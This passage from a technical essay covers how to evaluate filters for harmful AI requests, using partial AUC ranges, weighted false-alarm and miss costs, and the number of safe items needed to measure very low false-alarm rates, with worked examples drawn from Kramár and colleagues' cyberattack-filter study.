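Filter A has the lowest ordinary AUC but the highest area under the curve between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%. If the range starts at 1% instead, filter B has the highest area. The evaluator should therefore choose the range before seeing the results, and it should cover the false-alarm rates that the operator might use.

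### Weighing false alarms against misses

A fixed false-alarm rate is still a somewhat arbitrary limit. An operator may accept a rate of 0.12% instead of 0.1% if the filter then catches many more harmful items. To allow such trades, the operator can assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss, which is the expected weighted total of both kinds.

In their work on filters for cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on safe requests that resemble attacks a weight of 2. They wanted ordinary users almost never to trigger the filter, but considered an occasional false alarm on a safe lookalike acceptable. With one set of ordinary traffic and one set of attacks, the weighted error is

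[50 × F + 5 × (1 − H)]/55.

These weights apply to rates, so how they weigh a single miss against a single false alarm depends on the base rate. If 100 items in a million are harmful, one percentage point of F is about 10,000 false alarms, while one percentage point of misses is a single item. Weighting the first ten times as heavily as the second therefore treats one miss as equal to about 1,000 false alarms. If 1% of traffic were harmful, the same weights would treat one miss as equal to about ten false alarms.

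The next table gives each filter's lowest possible weighted error, with the best threshold for that filter.

| Weights | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and misses equally | 14.6% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| F ten times as much as misses | 4.2% | 4.7% | 6.4% |

With equal weights, C is the best filter and A the worst. With a weight ratio of ten to one, as in Kramár and colleagues' formula, the order reverses. Choosing the filter with the highest d' or AUC could not be right in both cases.

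Kramár and colleagues saw a similar change in their results. They first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the filters were missing too many attacks. For their selected probe, the higher weight cut misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms on ordinary traffic from 0.2% to 0.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, moved from eighth place to first.

That move came partly because Kramár and colleagues reset the probes' thresholds for each set of weights, while Gemini returned only a verdict and so made the same errors both times. Its balance of errors happened to suit the second set of weights better. Many of the differences between the leading filters were also within wide error bars.

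An operator who is unsure how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm can calculate the weighted error for several plausible weights. If one filter has the lowest weighted error for all of them, the operator can choose it without settling on an exact weight. Otherwise, the operator has to choose a weight by judging the harm and inconvenience each kind of error causes, which measures of separation such as d' do not capture.

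### How many safe items are enough?

One defense of d' is that very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. If a filter flags none of n safe items, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a filter with that rate has a (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%, chance of flagging none of them. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes flagged none of 812 long safe requests, so its rate on such requests is probably below 0.37%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe items with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

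Estimating a false-alarm rate takes more safe items than showing that it is below a limit. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, an evaluator would need about 96,000 safe items. Even on Kramár and colleagues' set of 33,132 ordinary requests, a filter with that rate would raise only about 33 false alarms, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.14%.

This uncertainty also affects the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 safe items and sets filter B's threshold so that it flags ten of them. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.17%, and the true hit rate from 21% to 33%. Testing more harmful items would not narrow these ranges, because the error comes from the threshold, which was set using the safe items.

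A fitted model can reduce this error because it uses all the safe scores instead of only the highest few. If the safe scores are normal, estimating their mean and standard deviation from 10,000 items locates the 0.1% threshold about four times as precisely as counting does. Counting would need about 15 times as many safe items to match that precision. This is a good reason to fit a curve to the scores, but it doesn't justify assuming equal variance, because the evaluator can estimate the slope from the same data.

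The shape of the tail matters most where the data are fewest. Suppose 0.5% of safe items are lookalikes whose scores average 3 instead of 0. A sample of 1,000 safe items would contain about five of them, which an evaluator could easily overlook. A normal curve fitted to all the safe scores would put the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate at about 3.17. The true rate there would be 0.29%, almost three times the target, and most of the false alarms would be lookalikes.

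An evaluator should therefore check that the zROC stays straight down to the lowest false-alarm rate the data can support, and extrapolate only a little beyond it. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.1% moves the threshold by 0.21 standard deviations, while lowering it from 5% to 0.1% moves the threshold by 1.45. The same error in the slope causes about seven times as much error in the predicted z-score of the hit rate over the longer distance.

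Operators of large services often do not need to extrapolate, because they have plenty of safe items. If only 100 items in a million are harmful, the share of all traffic that a filter flags can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so an operator can estimate that rate by running the filter on a million unlabelled items and counting the flags. Labelled harmful items are scarcer, but 1,000 of them are enough to measure a hit rate near 50% to within about three percentage points, if they represent the attacks the filter will face.

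An outside evaluator usually has no access to such traffic. When public datasets are too small to measure a very low false-alarm rate, a fitted curve may be the best available estimate. The evaluator should then report the lowest measured rate alongside the extrapolated result, and repeat the calculation with other plausible slopes.
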